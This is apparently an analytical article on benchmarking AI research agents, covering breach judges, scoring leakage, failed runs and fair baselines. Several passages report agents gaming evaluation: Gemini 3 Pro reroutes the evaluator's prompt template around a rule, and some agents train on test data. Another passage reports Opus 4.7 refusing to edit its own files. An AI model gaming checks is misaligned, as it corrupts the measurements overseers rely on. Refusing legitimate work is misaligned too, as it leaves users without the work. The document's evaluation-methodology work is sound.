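Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, so $r$ is about 14%. If the judge catches 80% of breaches, the true breach rate would be 16% with a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 6% with a false alarm rate of 10%. The flag count alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

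Human reviewers can learn a lot by reading a small number of runs. Ten runs chosen at random from the 84 would have an 81% chance of including at least one of the 12 flagged runs. To check for missed breaches, reviewers can read runs that the judge passed. If they find no breaches in 60 of these runs, probably fewer than 5% of all passed runs contain one.

### Scores on data the agent can query

An agent that obeys every rule can still get an inflated score if it uses the data that decides the official result to choose among many models. The Munich benchmark has this problem in at least four of its seven tasks.

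| Task | Data behind the official score | Could agents query it during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | Validation, 100,000 characters | Yes |
| Image classification | Validation, 10,000 images | Yes |
| Segmentation | Validation, 1,449 images | Yes |
| Text classification | 7,600 texts, used as validation data | Yes |
| Graph learning | Test, about 4,000 molecules | Unclear |
| Tabular prediction | Test, about 58,000 rows | Unclear |
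| Time series forecasting | Test, a four-month period | Unclear |

Kampa and colleagues describe the last three test sets as held out, but every agent's folder contained a copy of the dataset and the scoring program. GPT 5.5 ran that program's evaluation mode on its models during the session, including in the tabular task. The harness uses the same mode to produce the official score. Kampa and colleagues don't say whether the agent's copy could score the test data. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should check this and remove any test files from the agent's folder.

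A simple calculation shows how much the choice can matter. For a model with true accuracy $a$ and $n$ scoring examples, the random error in its score has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

If an agent tests $k$ equally good models whose errors are independent, the best score will exceed the true accuracy by an average of about $1.0\sigma$ for $k = 4$, $1.9\sigma$ for $k = 20$ and $2.5\sigma$ for $k = 100$, where $\sigma$ is the standard error of a single score. In the image task, with 69% accuracy and 10,000 images, $\sigma$ is 0.46 percentage points, so choosing the best of 20 models adds about 0.9 points. The actual effect is smaller because similar models tend to get the same images wrong.

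This is too little to change the main result in that task, where Opus 4.7 led Kimi K2.6 by almost ten points even though Kimi launched far more training scripts. In the news task, the same calculation gives an inflation of up to 0.6 points for 20 models. The three Claude models' averages in that task are within 0.03 points of each other, so the differences are too small to rank them.

*PostTrainBench* lets agents query the target test through the evaluation script, which is a weakness on all seven of its tests. AIME 2025 has the largest weight in the overall average but only 30 problems, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points to a model's AIME score.

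Bespoke Labs avoids the problem by showing agents only validation scores. Whenever a submission sets a new validation record, the organizers also score it on the sealed test set. They then report the relative gap between the validation score $V$ and the test score $T$, both averaged over the run and across tasks:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{V - T}{\max(|V|, |T|)}$$

A large gap is a warning but not proof of overfitting, since the hidden examples may simply be harder.

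The Munich image task would be easy to repair. The organizers could set aside 10,000 of the 100,000 training images for agents to query and keep the current validation images for a single final score. This would reduce the training data by a tenth. The segmentation task has only 1,464 labeled training images, so it would be better to split its validation set and accept a noisier result.

### Legitimate moves that nobody foresaw

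Sonnet 4.6's winning segmentation entry averages its predictions over mirrored images inside the model, so the locked evaluator calls the model once and receives the combined answer. Kampa and colleagues report that it beat the runner-up by 0.034 mIoU, but in their table of best runs, Opus 4.6 is only 0.005 behind. The 0.034 figure matches the gap to GPT 5.5.

This was legitimate because it used no forbidden data, did not alter the evaluator, and would also improve predictions on new images. It makes the model slower, so organizers who care about speed should limit the computation per image in the next version of the benchmark. They should not disqualify an agent under a rule that didn't exist when it ran.

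A *PostTrainBench* run by Gemini 3 Pro is harder to judge. The evaluator formats prompts with a fixed template for each base model, and the rules forbid editing these templates. Gemini had trained its model with a different template. It didn't edit the template files, but it changed its own model's settings so that the evaluator used another template, and it disclosed this in its final message. The change defeated the purpose of the rule, which was to hold formatting constant so that scores would reflect training alone. The disclosure is a good reason not to call the change deception, but the score still wasn't comparable with the others. The organizers later reran affected runs by five agents that had edited the template.

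In unclear cases, organizers can ask whether the agent improved the trained model or changed how the benchmark measured it. By that standard, blending several models is acceptable. So is Opus 4.5's writing of medical questions and answers for fine-tuning, since *PostTrainBench* lets agents choose their own data. If organizers close a loophole after some agents have run, they should repeat the affected runs or keep the old and new results separate.

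### Runs that fail without a breach

Six Munich runs ended without a usable score even though the agent broke no rule. Kampa and colleagues count them as failures in each agent's success rate but leave them out of its average score. That choice determines which agent ranks first. The table below shows the results if each failed run gets the starting baseline's score instead.

| Agent | Failed runs | Published improvement | Failed runs scored as the baseline |
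|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 30.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 29.3% | 27.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0 | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 28.1% | 27.0% |

Changing how failures are counted moves GPT 5.5 from third place to first. Both methods are reasonable. Leaving failures out estimates how good a model is when the agent delivers one, while including them estimates what a user can expect from an attempt. Because the choice can change the winner, organizers have to pick a method before they see the results. The four agents are too close for either column to be treated as the true ranking.

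Refusals raise the same issue. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its own folder for suspicious third-party code and declined to edit them. Kampa and colleagues added a note to every agent's instructions saying that the files belonged to the agent, and made no other changes for individual models. One refusal still occurred. Giving every agent the same note was fair. Counting the remaining refusal as a failure is also fair if the score is meant to show what users get. A benchmark that measures only research ability could allow one repeat after a refusal, as long as the same rule applies to every agent.

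Organizers can prevent many unloadable files by giving agents a program that loads a saved model exactly as the final evaluator will. The program takes little time to run, and rejecting an unloadable file is easier to justify if the agent skipped this check. Organizers should repeat a run that ended because of a fault in their own equipment, such as a server failure. Someone who hasn't seen the score should use the logs to decide whether a run qualifies.

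## Why published scores are not comparable

An accuracy of 69% means little by itself, so benchmark papers often print a score from an earlier paper or a leaderboard next to the agents' results. The two scores may have been produced under different conditions, but readers tend to treat the comparison as a contest that one side won. The people behind the published score may have had more data, larger images or months of tuning, while the agents may have had newer methods and a more convenient split of the data. The published score can therefore be much too hard or much too easy to beat, and organizers have to compare the conditions one at a time to find out which.

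### A checklist for auditing a reference

| Condition | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Did the model start from weights learned on other data, and how recent were they? |
| Extra data | Did training use examples, labels or other resources that the agent doesn't get? |
| Input resolution | How large were the images, or how long the texts, in training and in scoring? |
| Data split | Are the training examples and the scoring examples the same ones? |
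| Metric and units | Are the formula, the units and the prompt format the same? |
| Model size | How many parameters did the model have, and would it fit on the agent's hardware? |
| Ensembling | Does the score come from one model or from several combined? |
| Test-time averaging | Does each prediction average over altered copies of the input? |
| Training time | How long did the final run take, and how much tuning came before it? |
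| Hardware | Which processors did the authors use, and how many? |
| Selection | Is the score an average, or the best of several runs or submissions? |

Papers often leave some of these questions open, especially how much tuning preceded the reported run. Organizers should count an unanswered question as a difference, because they can't match a condition that the paper doesn't report.

It also helps to note which score each difference favors. If every difference favors the published score and the agent still beats it, the win is convincing. If some differences favor the agent and others favor the published score, the comparison shows very little about which is better, however large the gap.

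### How much the conditions can change a score

Some benchmark papers give figures for the same models or agents under different conditions.

| What changed | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt format, with the same untrained models | 7.5% | 18.1% | *PostTrainBench* |
| Eight attempts per contest instead of one (o1-preview) | 16.9% | 34.1% | Chan and colleagues |
| 100 hours per contest instead of 24 (GPT-4o) | 8.7% | 11.8% | Chan and colleagues |
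| Two GPUs instead of one (GPT-4o) | 8.7% | 10.2% | Chan and colleagues |
| No GPU instead of one (GPT-4o) | 8.7% | 9.1% | Chan and colleagues |
| A blend of models instead of a single model (GPT 5.5) | 2.127 bits | 1.973 bits | Calculated from Kampa and colleagues |

The first row involves no training. *PostTrainBench* normally tests every model with a fixed chat template, which wraps each question in conversation markers, and includes no solved examples in the prompt on six of its seven tests. The organizers also tested the base models, which no agent had trained, with solved examples and without the template. Their average score more than doubled, which put them ahead of 16 of the 22 agent setups. Anyone who took a base model's score from a paper that used the second format would conclude that most agents had made their models worse.

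The medal rates come from 2024 agents that are now obsolete, but the experiments still show which conditions can affect scores. The eight-attempt figure is the estimated chance that at least one attempt wins a medal, so an ordinary single attempt would look half as good as it was if compared with a published best-of-eight score. The longer runs also let the agent try more solutions, so time alone may not explain the whole gain.

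Hardware made no clear difference, since the standard errors in those rows reach two percentage points. Chan and colleagues read several of the logs and found no attempt to use the second GPU, which a human team would probably have used. The value of extra hardware therefore depends on who is using it, so organizers have no standard correction to subtract.

The last row compares runs with the same agent, task and time limit, though it is not a controlled experiment. In the Munich language modeling task, GPT 5.5 blended models in only one of its five runs. That run combined four small language models with simple counts of character sequences and reached 1.973 bits per byte, about 7% better than the 2.127 average of the other four. Without the blend, GPT 5.5's average would have narrowly missed the published reference of 2.120 instead of beating it.

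Organizers can measure several other effects on their own benchmark, which is more useful than relying on an effect size from a different dataset. Scoring one saved image model with and without mirrored copies takes minutes, and training the starting baseline at two image sizes takes two runs. The separate effects may not sum to the combined effect, since a blend of ten models may gain less from mirrored images than a single model does.

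### Where the Munich references come from

Kampa and colleagues include published scores only for orientation, but also call them an "aspirational upper bound" for agents working under the benchmark's restrictions. An appendix explains where each score comes from.

| Task | Reference | Origin | Best agent average | Agents ahead, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modeling (lower is better) | 2.120 | nanoGPT, a small training program by Karpathy | 2.086 | 2 |
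| Image classification | 0.627 | DenseNet-style network, 2019 | 0.690 | 4 |
| Segmentation | None | | 0.832 | |
| Graph learning | 0.848 | Top entry on a public leaderboard | 0.778 | 0 |
| Tabular prediction | 0.969 | TabNet, a neural network for tables | 0.972 | 2 |
| Time series forecasting (lower is better) | 0.375 | PatchTST, a transformer for forecasting | 0.376 | 0 |
| Text classification | 0.905 | Character-level network, 2015 | 0.932 | 4 |

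The agents' best average scores beat four of the six references, so those four are not upper bounds. Their best single runs also beat a fifth, the forecasting reference.

In the audit, Kampa and colleagues found no peer-reviewed segmentation result at a resolution similar to the benchmark's 224 by 224 pixels. They left the entry empty, which is better than printing a number that readers would misuse. Published results on Pascal VOC mostly use 512 by 512 crops, which have 5.2 times as many pixels. They also use extra labels from SBD and encoders pretrained on ImageNet. Resolution affects the scoring too, because shrinking the correct labeling removes thin objects and moves boundaries.

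The language modeling reference needed a change of units. nanoGPT reports its loss as 1.4697 nats, which are based on the natural logarithm, while the benchmark uses bits. Because each character here takes one byte, the conversion is

$$\frac{1.4697}{\ln 2} = 2.120 \text{ bits per byte.}$$

Without the conversion, nanoGPT would seem to beat the best agent's average by about 30%, but after it the agent is ahead by 1.6%. According to nanoGPT's documentation, the reference is a demonstration that takes about three minutes on one A100. It was not a serious attempt at a record, and the agents had 40 minutes.

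The image classification comparison is one of the closest matches in the set. The reference network trained from scratch on the same images at the same resolution, and the paper reported the network's best validation accuracy. But that score comes from a single 2019 paper, and the agents could draw on seven more years of published training techniques. Their six-point lead is good evidence that they know those techniques, though it doesn't mean they would beat a specialist who trained a network today.

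The graph learning reference is the only one from a maintained leaderboard, and the only one that is far ahead of the agents. The winning entry is an ensemble with about 993 million parameters. Kampa and colleagues call this roughly 30,000 times larger than their starting baseline, which they describe as having 33,000 parameters. That can't be right. The baseline has five layers with a width of 300, and a single matrix connecting two layers of that width has $300 \times 300 = 90{,}000$ weights. If each layer contains two such matrices, the total is

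$$\underbrace{64 \times 300 + 300 \times 300}_{\text{first layer}} + \underbrace{4 \times 2 \times 300 \times 300}_{\text{other four layers}} \approx 830{,}000,$$

where 64 is the size of the input for each atom. The small remaining parts bring the count closer to a million, so the ensemble is about 1,000 times larger. The figure of 33,000 is also the number of training molecules in the paper's overview of the tasks, so the authors probably copied the wrong column.

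Even the corrected ratio may exaggerate the difference in compute, because parameter counts are a fair guide to compute only for models of the same kind. The ensemble blends graph networks with random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. If much of the parameter count consists of branching rules in those trees, training may have taken far less compute than a neural network of that size would need.

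In tabular prediction, the data split favors the agents. TabNet trained on 309,871 rows, while the agents had about 465,000, 50% more, and the test rows also differed. The extra data could explain GPT 5.5's whole average lead, which is only a third of a percentage point. Its winning blend included a nearest-neighbor classifier, which benefits directly from having more rows to look up.

The news classification reference had an advantage of its own because it was trained on additional texts, created by replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus. A strict ban on outside data would rule out this technique. On the other hand, Kampa and colleagues chose the best network that reads individual characters, while GPT 5.5's winning entry also used word statistics. A better reference would be the best published method of any kind that learns only from the supplied articles.

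Besides image classification, forecasting allows the closest comparison with a published result. PatchTST used the same 336 hours of history and the same division into training, validation and test months. No agent's average score beat it, though Opus 4.7's came within 0.3%. Two agents beat it in their best runs, but the better of those runs, by Kimi K2.6, also used the validation months for training.

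Kampa and colleagues say the scores are not comparable partly because most of the referenced works used pretrained weights. But their appendix describes the image and news references as trained from scratch, so this explanation fits the omitted segmentation results better than the references they kept. The actual differences vary by task, so a general disclaimer hides them.

### Kaggle medals

Contest results seem like better baselines than scores from papers, because many people competed on one task under the same rules. In MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues give an agent the medal its score would have earned on Kaggle's final leaderboard. A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 40% in contests with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 in contests with 250 to 999 teams, and the top 10% in contests with 1,000 or more.

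Several conditions favored the human entrants. They often had weeks or months, while an agent had 24 hours on one A10, a modest data-center GPU. Kaggle also lets entrants submit up to five times a day in many contests and shows them a score on part of the test data, while the agents could only check whether their submission file was valid.

The agents had advantages too. They could use methods and pretrained models that didn't exist when some of the contests took place. The winners' explanations are also online, so the language model may have learned them. Chan and colleagues tested for this by rewriting all 75 task descriptions to make the contests harder to recognize. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of runs with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals, so recognizing a contest probably helped it little. The result may not hold for later models, which may have memorized more.

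The test data differs as well. Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret, so for many contests the researchers made new test sets from the public training data, usually using a tenth of it. They also rewrote the scoring programs. They confirmed that sample and gold-medal entries scored about as they had on Kaggle, which is a sensible check for large errors, but even a small error can change whether an entry earns a medal.

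Suppose a contest scores accuracy, the bronze threshold is 90.0%, and an agent's model has a true accuracy of 89.5%. On a new test set of 1,000 examples, chance moves the score up or down by about one percentage point. The model would reach the threshold about 30% of the time although it doesn't deserve a medal. Over 75 contests, such errors partly cancel out, so the medal rate is more reliable than any single medal.

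The comparison with human titles is even weaker. Kaggle requires five gold medals for the title of Grandmaster, and o1-preview averaged seven in MLE-bench. But Chan and colleagues note that they changed the data and scoring, that some of the contests never awarded medals, and that the agent had newer technology than the human competitors. A reader who sees only the medal counts could easily believe that the model had earned a title that takes people years of live competition.

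Comparison becomes harder still when later papers take the agents' scores from the MLE-bench leaderboard. *EurekAgent* (2026) compares a new research agent with leaderboard entries on seven contests. The new agent ran once on each and won a medal in six (85.7%). Where a rival had reported a range over several runs, the paper used the top of the range, which favored the rival. But with only seven runs, one more failure would have lowered the new agent's rate by 14 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends from about 42% to nearly 100%.

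Borrowed leaderboard entries also need the full audit, because the systems behind them may have used different language models, GPUs and numbers of attempts. They may also have received different feedback from the scoring program. A system that gets its test score after every attempt has a much easier task than one that is told only whether its file is valid.

### The best published score as an opponent

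In *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) took 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers. Their target for each task was the best published score, which they call the human state of the art. They started from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that collected results from papers. For each task, they checked the score in the original paper, confirmed that the metric and data split were identical, and looked for a better score. This process is more careful than that of most benchmarks, and it covers two items on the checklist.

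The other conditions still differ. Each agent had 24 hours on one H200 GPU and could use pretrained models. The organizers supplied a local collection of these models, the newest from 2021. They tested 14 combinations of language model and scaffold, with at least ten runs per task. Agents beat the published score on four tasks.

| Task | Published score | Best agent score | How the winning methods differed |
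|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relation between two sentences | 0.905 | 0.931 | One fine-tuned network against a combination of two kinds of network |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.85 | 0.89 | One network with a new loss function against a weighted average of three models |
| Meaning of ambiguous pronouns | 0.85 | 0.88 | A 3-billion-parameter model from 2020 papers against a newer pretrained model |
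| Demand for ride services (error, lower is better) | 1.185 | 1.153 | A general forecasting model not trained on this data against a network trained on it |

All four wins have a plausible explanation other than better research. In the first two, the agents combined several models while the published methods used one. In the third, the agent fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large in the standard way, and most of the improvement probably came from the pretraining done by that model's developers. In the fourth, the agent's model was trained specifically for the ride data, while the published model was a general one that had never trained on it.

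The agents deserve credit for choosing a good newer model and for combining several models, which are both useful skills. Lupidi and colleagues are right to describe the methods behind each win. They call the first win an original solution, but training a second model to combine the outputs of others is an old technique in contests. A published score may also be low just because few people have tried to raise it.

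The wins also involve selection, because an agent counted as beating the reference if at least one of its runs did. The best of ten runs that differ only by chance lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. Published scores may also come from the best run, so this doesn't necessarily favor the agents, but an average over runs would have been a safer basis for the claim.

On a set of mathematical word problems, by contrast, the comparison favors the published result. The published score of 94.2% comes from GPT-4 with a special prompt. The agents had to write a program that trains and uses its own model, and the supplied models were much weaker than GPT-4. The agents scored close to zero on the benchmark's normalized scale. The rules were not entirely to blame, because the agents were allowed to download newer open models, which could have helped a great deal. But the gap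 mostly reflects the difference between GPT-4 and the models the agents had available. The agents in these tests were also much weaker than current ones, so the count of four wins is out of date.

The published score affects more than the number of wins, because Lupidi and colleagues use it to set the scale for every agent. The normalized score is

$$\mathrm{NS} = \frac{\phi(s) - \phi(s_{\min})}{\phi(s_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \phi(s_{\min})}, \qquad \phi(s) = -\log_{10}|s - s_{\mathrm{opt}}|,$$

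where $s$ is the agent's score, $s_{\min}$ the worst score of any agent, $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the published score and $s_{\mathrm{opt}}$ the best possible score. The logarithm rewards each tenfold reduction in error equally.

If the worst agent on the first task in the table got 50% right, an agent with 88% would have a normalized score of 0.86. If someone had already published the combined model with 93.1%, the same agent would get 0.72. The ranking within the task would stay the same, but the task would count for less in the overall average. A weak reference can thus change the overall ranking even if nobody compares an agent with it directly.

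### Official models with far more compute

*PostTrainBench* uses the developers' official instruction-tuned models as its reference. The best agent trailed them by about 28 percentage points in the March version and about 23 in the ICML version.

Developers typically train their official models for thousands of GPU-hours, compared with ten for an agent, and expert teams refine the training over many attempts. But the agents had the advantage of a narrower task. An agent could train a separate model for each of the 28 combinations of base model and test, while each official model had to handle all seven tests as well as ordinary conversation, other languages and safety.

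Where agents outscored the official models, they did so by focusing on a single benchmark. On function calling, one agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's official version, and SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, compared with 84%. *PostTrainBench* calls these successes narrow, but it also describes them as agents beating human engineering. Google's engineers weren't trying to maximize this one score, so the results don't show what they could have achieved. The 89% also came from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which often trained on the function-calling test data, so anyone citing that result should check the run first.

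The third win was in graduate-level science, where the agent's version of Gemma scored 33% and the official one 31%. The difference could easily be chance, although *PostTrainBench* calls it a substantial gain. With 448 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and guessing alone would give 25%.

The overall gap is also hard to interpret because it combines a difference in skill with a difference in compute, and these two averages are not enough to separate them. *PostTrainBench* takes the gap as a sign that full automation of this kind of training was still out of reach. That may have been true, but nobody knows what the official teams would achieve in ten hours on one H100, or what the agents would achieve with thousands of GPU-hours.

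PreTrainBench has the same problem with its human-built reference models. One of them is Pythia 1.4B, which the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, this took

$$6 \times 1.4 \times 10^{9} \times 3 \times 10^{11} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOPs,}$$

or about 4.6 times what an agent can use in 24 hours on 16 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. If the agent's program runs more slowly, the ratio is higher.

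Pythia also has disadvantages in this comparison. It dates from 2023, and the agents can look up later training recipes and use better-filtered text. EleutherAI built the Pythia models to study how language models develop during training, not to get the highest possible scores. An agent that beats Pythia with a quarter of the compute has done something useful, but part of its improvement comes from better data and methods that other people have published since 2023.

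Pythia allows a closer comparison because EleutherAI released copies of the model from many points in training. The copy at about 65 billion tokens had used roughly as much compute as an agent gets. Comparing the agent's model with this copy slightly favors the agent, because a run designed for 300 billion tokens does worse at 65 billion than a run designed to stop there.

### When to show a published score anyway

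Leaving out every published score would deprive readers of useful context. Few people know whether 0.778 is a good AUROC for predicting HIV inhibition, and the leaderboard score of 0.848 shows that much better models exist. Published scores can also help expose faults in the benchmark. If every agent far exceeds a strong published score after 40 minutes of training, the organizers should check for leaked test data before accepting the results.

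A published score should appear with its conditions and without a rank. The leaderboard of *PostTrainBench* does this reasonably well with a footnote that calls the official models "Not directly comparable" because their training usually exceeds the agents' limits. The note would be better still if it also mentioned that the agents could specialize. For the Munich tabular task, a complete label could read:

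TabNet's published accuracy of 0.969 is included for reference and is not ranked. TabNet was trained on 309,871 rows, compared with about 465,000 for the agents, and was scored on different test rows. Training time and hardware were not matched either.

A label of this kind takes three lines and shows readers that the agents had more data. It belongs directly under the table, since readers who copy a table rarely copy the appendix. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, copies its *PostTrainBench* scores from the public leaderboard and keeps the name of each agent's scaffold with them, which preserves at least one important condition. Because the scores are copies, they don't independently confirm the leaderboard's results.

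Organizers should also keep published scores out of their formulas. *PostTrainBench* weights each of its seven tests by

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

scaled so that the weights add up to one. Here $s_i^{\text{official}}$ and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ are the average scores of the official and the untouched models on test $i$. Tests on which the developers achieved little improvement therefore count for more. Competition mathematics gets a weight of 23% and function calling 7%, so the developers' priorities partly determine how much each of the agents' skills is worth.

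With equal weights, the top five agents would keep their order, but Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code would rise from tenth place to seventh. Neither set of weights is the correct one, but equal weights, or weights the organizers fixed using their judgment, would at least not change when a company releases a better model.

Claims in the text need the same care as the tables. Organizers can accurately write that an agent "scored higher than a 2019 network trained on the same images," but not that it "outperformed human researchers," because no human researcher worked under the agent's conditions. To support a claim about human researchers, they need to compare the agent with people who worked under those conditions, or at least with reference models whose training is fully documented. LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* provides a set of such models, which are openly trained language models intended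 as baselines for other training runs.

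## Building baselines under the same budget

A published score is a poor baseline for an agent because it was produced under different conditions. In a matched baseline, a method or a person gets the same data, hardware, time and evaluation as the agent. Organizers can build a matched baseline in four ways.

| Baseline | What the organizers do | Main cost | What an agent shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|---|
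| Tuned starting program | Train the supplied program for the full budget and tune its settings | GPU time | It did more than train for longer |
| Published method, rerun | Run a known method under the benchmark's rules | Engineering and GPU time | It found something better for these conditions |
| Human experts | Give people the same machine and the same clock | Wages | It did better than those people in that time |
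| Public record | Start the agent from a dated entry in an open contest | Checking the history and rerunning the entry | It improved on work that many people had already refined |

### A well-tuned starting program

The cheapest opponent is the program that the agent receives, but only if someone has trained it properly. In the Munich language modeling task, the starting baseline is a four-layer network that Kampa and colleagues trained for five epochs on 900,000 characters. Each weight update uses 64 passages of 256 characters. If an epoch covers the text once, the whole run had only

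$$\frac{5 \times 900{,}000}{64 \times 256} \approx 275$$

updates. For the first 200 of them, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was still rising to its full value. The network has about 3 million parameters, so the run took roughly $8.5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs. That is about 0.03% of what an agent can use in its 40 minutes at 40% of the GPU's peak speed.

Such a weak baseline makes the agents' improvements look large. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on the baseline's 3.438 bits per byte by 39.3%, but the same result is only 1.6% better than the 2.120 from nanoGPT's three-minute demonstration. Replacing this one baseline would lower Opus 4.7's overall improvement from 30.2% to 24.8%. The nanoGPT network is also larger, so training the baseline for longer might not close the whole gap between the two. Kampa and colleagues don't report how the unchanged program does after 40 minutes.

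The other baselines also ran for five epochs, except in segmentation (15) and tabular prediction (40). Five epochs leave some models more undertrained than others, which inflates the improvement much more on some tasks. In forecasting, where the baseline was linear, the best agent average beat it by only 2%.

The simplest remedy is to run the supplied program for the full time limit, with its learning rate schedule stretched to match, and keep the checkpoint with the best validation score. If an agent beats this result, longer training alone doesn't explain its improvement. Five such runs on every Munich task would take no more GPU time than testing one more agent.

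Organizers can go further and tune the program's settings. Machine learning researchers have often neglected this step in their own papers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed this for language model training. Many earlier papers had claimed that their optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time, repeating the process until no change improved the results.

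Several of the earlier papers had used the same AdamW recipe as their baseline. Tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, so a poor learning rate in the baseline could by itself have made another optimizer look twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

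*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that generate data by gradually removing noise. Most of the apparent gains over AdamW disappeared when it was tuned as carefully as the alternatives. No alternative beat it on two of the four tasks, and on the third, the winners led by at most 0.006 perplexity. On the fourth, two optimizers kept a real lead of six to seven.

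*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, lists settings to tune in an AdamW baseline, including the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the limit on the size of gradients, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. It also recommends giving every method a comparable tuning budget. In a benchmark for agents, that could mean tuning the baseline with an automatic search that gets the same two hours on the same GPU as the agent, including time for its final training run. An engineer who tunes for a week will probably produce a stronger baseline, but its budget no longer matches the agent's, and the results table should state how long the tuning took.

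Wen and colleagues also found that settings do not transfer reliably between optimizers. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, so using one optimizer's value for the other would handicap the second. Results from the middle of a run can also mislead, because the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate falls toward the end.

Hardware can also affect which baseline performs best. In two 2025 comparisons of optimizers, Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Their 128 processors ran efficiently only with batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the other group's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of 100,000 or fewer. Organizers should therefore tune a baseline on the machine that the agents will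 use.

The program an agent starts from can differ from the baseline its result is compared with. Organizers can give the agent a weak program, which leaves it plenty to improve, and compare the result with a tuned version that the agent never sees. If the benchmark tests whether agents can invent methods, giving them the tuned version makes more sense, because recovering ordinary settings should get no credit.

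### A published method rerun under the benchmark's rules

Organizers can turn a published method into a fair baseline by running it themselves. They first reproduce its published score under the original conditions, because otherwise a low score under the benchmark's rules could be due to a bug. They then remove anything the benchmark forbids, adapt the method to the time limit and hardware, retune it, and run it as many times as they run each agent.

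Garikaparthi and colleagues built ResearchGym's five tasks from papers at leading 2025 conferences. A language model and automatic filters narrowed 1,387 papers to 90 with public code, objective scoring and modest hardware needs, and people chose the final five. The team then removed each paper's new method from its code but kept the datasets, the scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison.

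Each task therefore has two fixed points of comparison, with the supplied older methods as the lower one and the original paper's solution as the upper one. Garikaparthi and colleagues put that withheld solution back into the code and got scores close to the published ones, which shows that the upper score is reachable in the environment the agents use.

Development time is not matched. An agent has 12 to 24 hours to find and test an idea, while the authors had no such limit. The upper anchor therefore measures how good a known solution is, not what a person could invent in a day. The lower anchor may be too low, since authors have little incentive to tune the methods they hope to beat. Rerunning those methods with proper tuning would show whether it is.

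An agent using GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in only one of 15 runs. In that run it also beat the authors' solution, on a task about explaining predictions from time series. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, but comparing agents with both the baselines and the authors' solution is still useful because it distinguishes an agent that slightly improves on old methods from one that matches the research result.

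ResearchGym's normalized score divides the agent's score by the authors' score, so it uses only one of the two anchors. Suppose the older method scores 80 and the authors' method scores 84. An agent that submits the older method unchanged gets 80/84, or about 0.95, which looks close to success even though the agent has covered none of the distance between the anchors.

### Did the OLMo 2 baseline have the same budget?

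Zhou and colleagues ran human-built systems on the same hardware as the agents in all six tasks of Singularity-Bench. In the language modeling task, the baseline is OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which they retrained from scratch using its published recipe. They also tried a related 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3 7B, but kept the smaller one because it scored better.

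The baseline reached a perplexity of 14.17. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 12.77, which is 9.9% lower, and three other agents also beat the baseline.

| | OLMo 2 baseline | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and time | Four GB300s, 12 hours | Four GB300s, 12 hours |
| Parameters, without token tables | 1.07 billion | 0.68 billion |
| Training tokens | 31.4 billion | 21.6 billion |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |
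| Optimizer | AdamW | Muon |
| Final fall in the learning rate | Last 1.3% of training | Last 40% of training |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 |

The baseline and Opus 5.5 had the same hardware and time limit. The baseline had slightly more time to train, because Opus 5.5 spent its first 44 minutes preparing its main run. The baseline also performed about twice as many operations, so a lack of compute cannot explain why it lost.

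The two runs were not equally well tuned for their length. OLMo 2's developers wrote their recipe for a run of trillions of tokens, and Zhou and colleagues followed it with little change for a run of 31.4 billion tokens. Opus 5.5 chose its model size after measuring the speed of the hardware, used half the batch size, and planned its learning rate around the deadline. An engineer with the same 12 hours would probably have changed some of these settings too. The result is good evidence that Opus 5.5 can adapt a training recipe to a short run and beat someone who leaves the recipe mostly unchanged, but it doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would beat the people who wrote the recipe.

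The reported model sizes also suggest that the baseline may have used a different tokenizer from the agents. The baseline has 1.48 billion parameters in total, which leaves 0.41 billion for the tables that store its vocabulary. That fits OLMo 2's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The Qwen3 vocabulary, which the agents had to use, has about 152,000 tokens and would need about 0.62 billion parameters. The reported total may just be the official model size, but Zhou and colleagues should state which tokenizer the baseline used, because the two perplexities are not comparable if the tokenizers differ.

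In the task where agents continue the pretraining of a Llama model, comparing agents only with the human-designed data mixture would have hidden how badly some of them did. Every submitted model went through the same stage of reinforcement learning before the final test. The human-designed mixture reached 17.5% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues added two simple controls, one with equal shares of all 15 supplied datasets (11.7%) and one that skipped the extra pretraining (9.5%). Five of the 11 agents did worse than the equal mixture, and four of those also did worse than the control with no extra pretraining.

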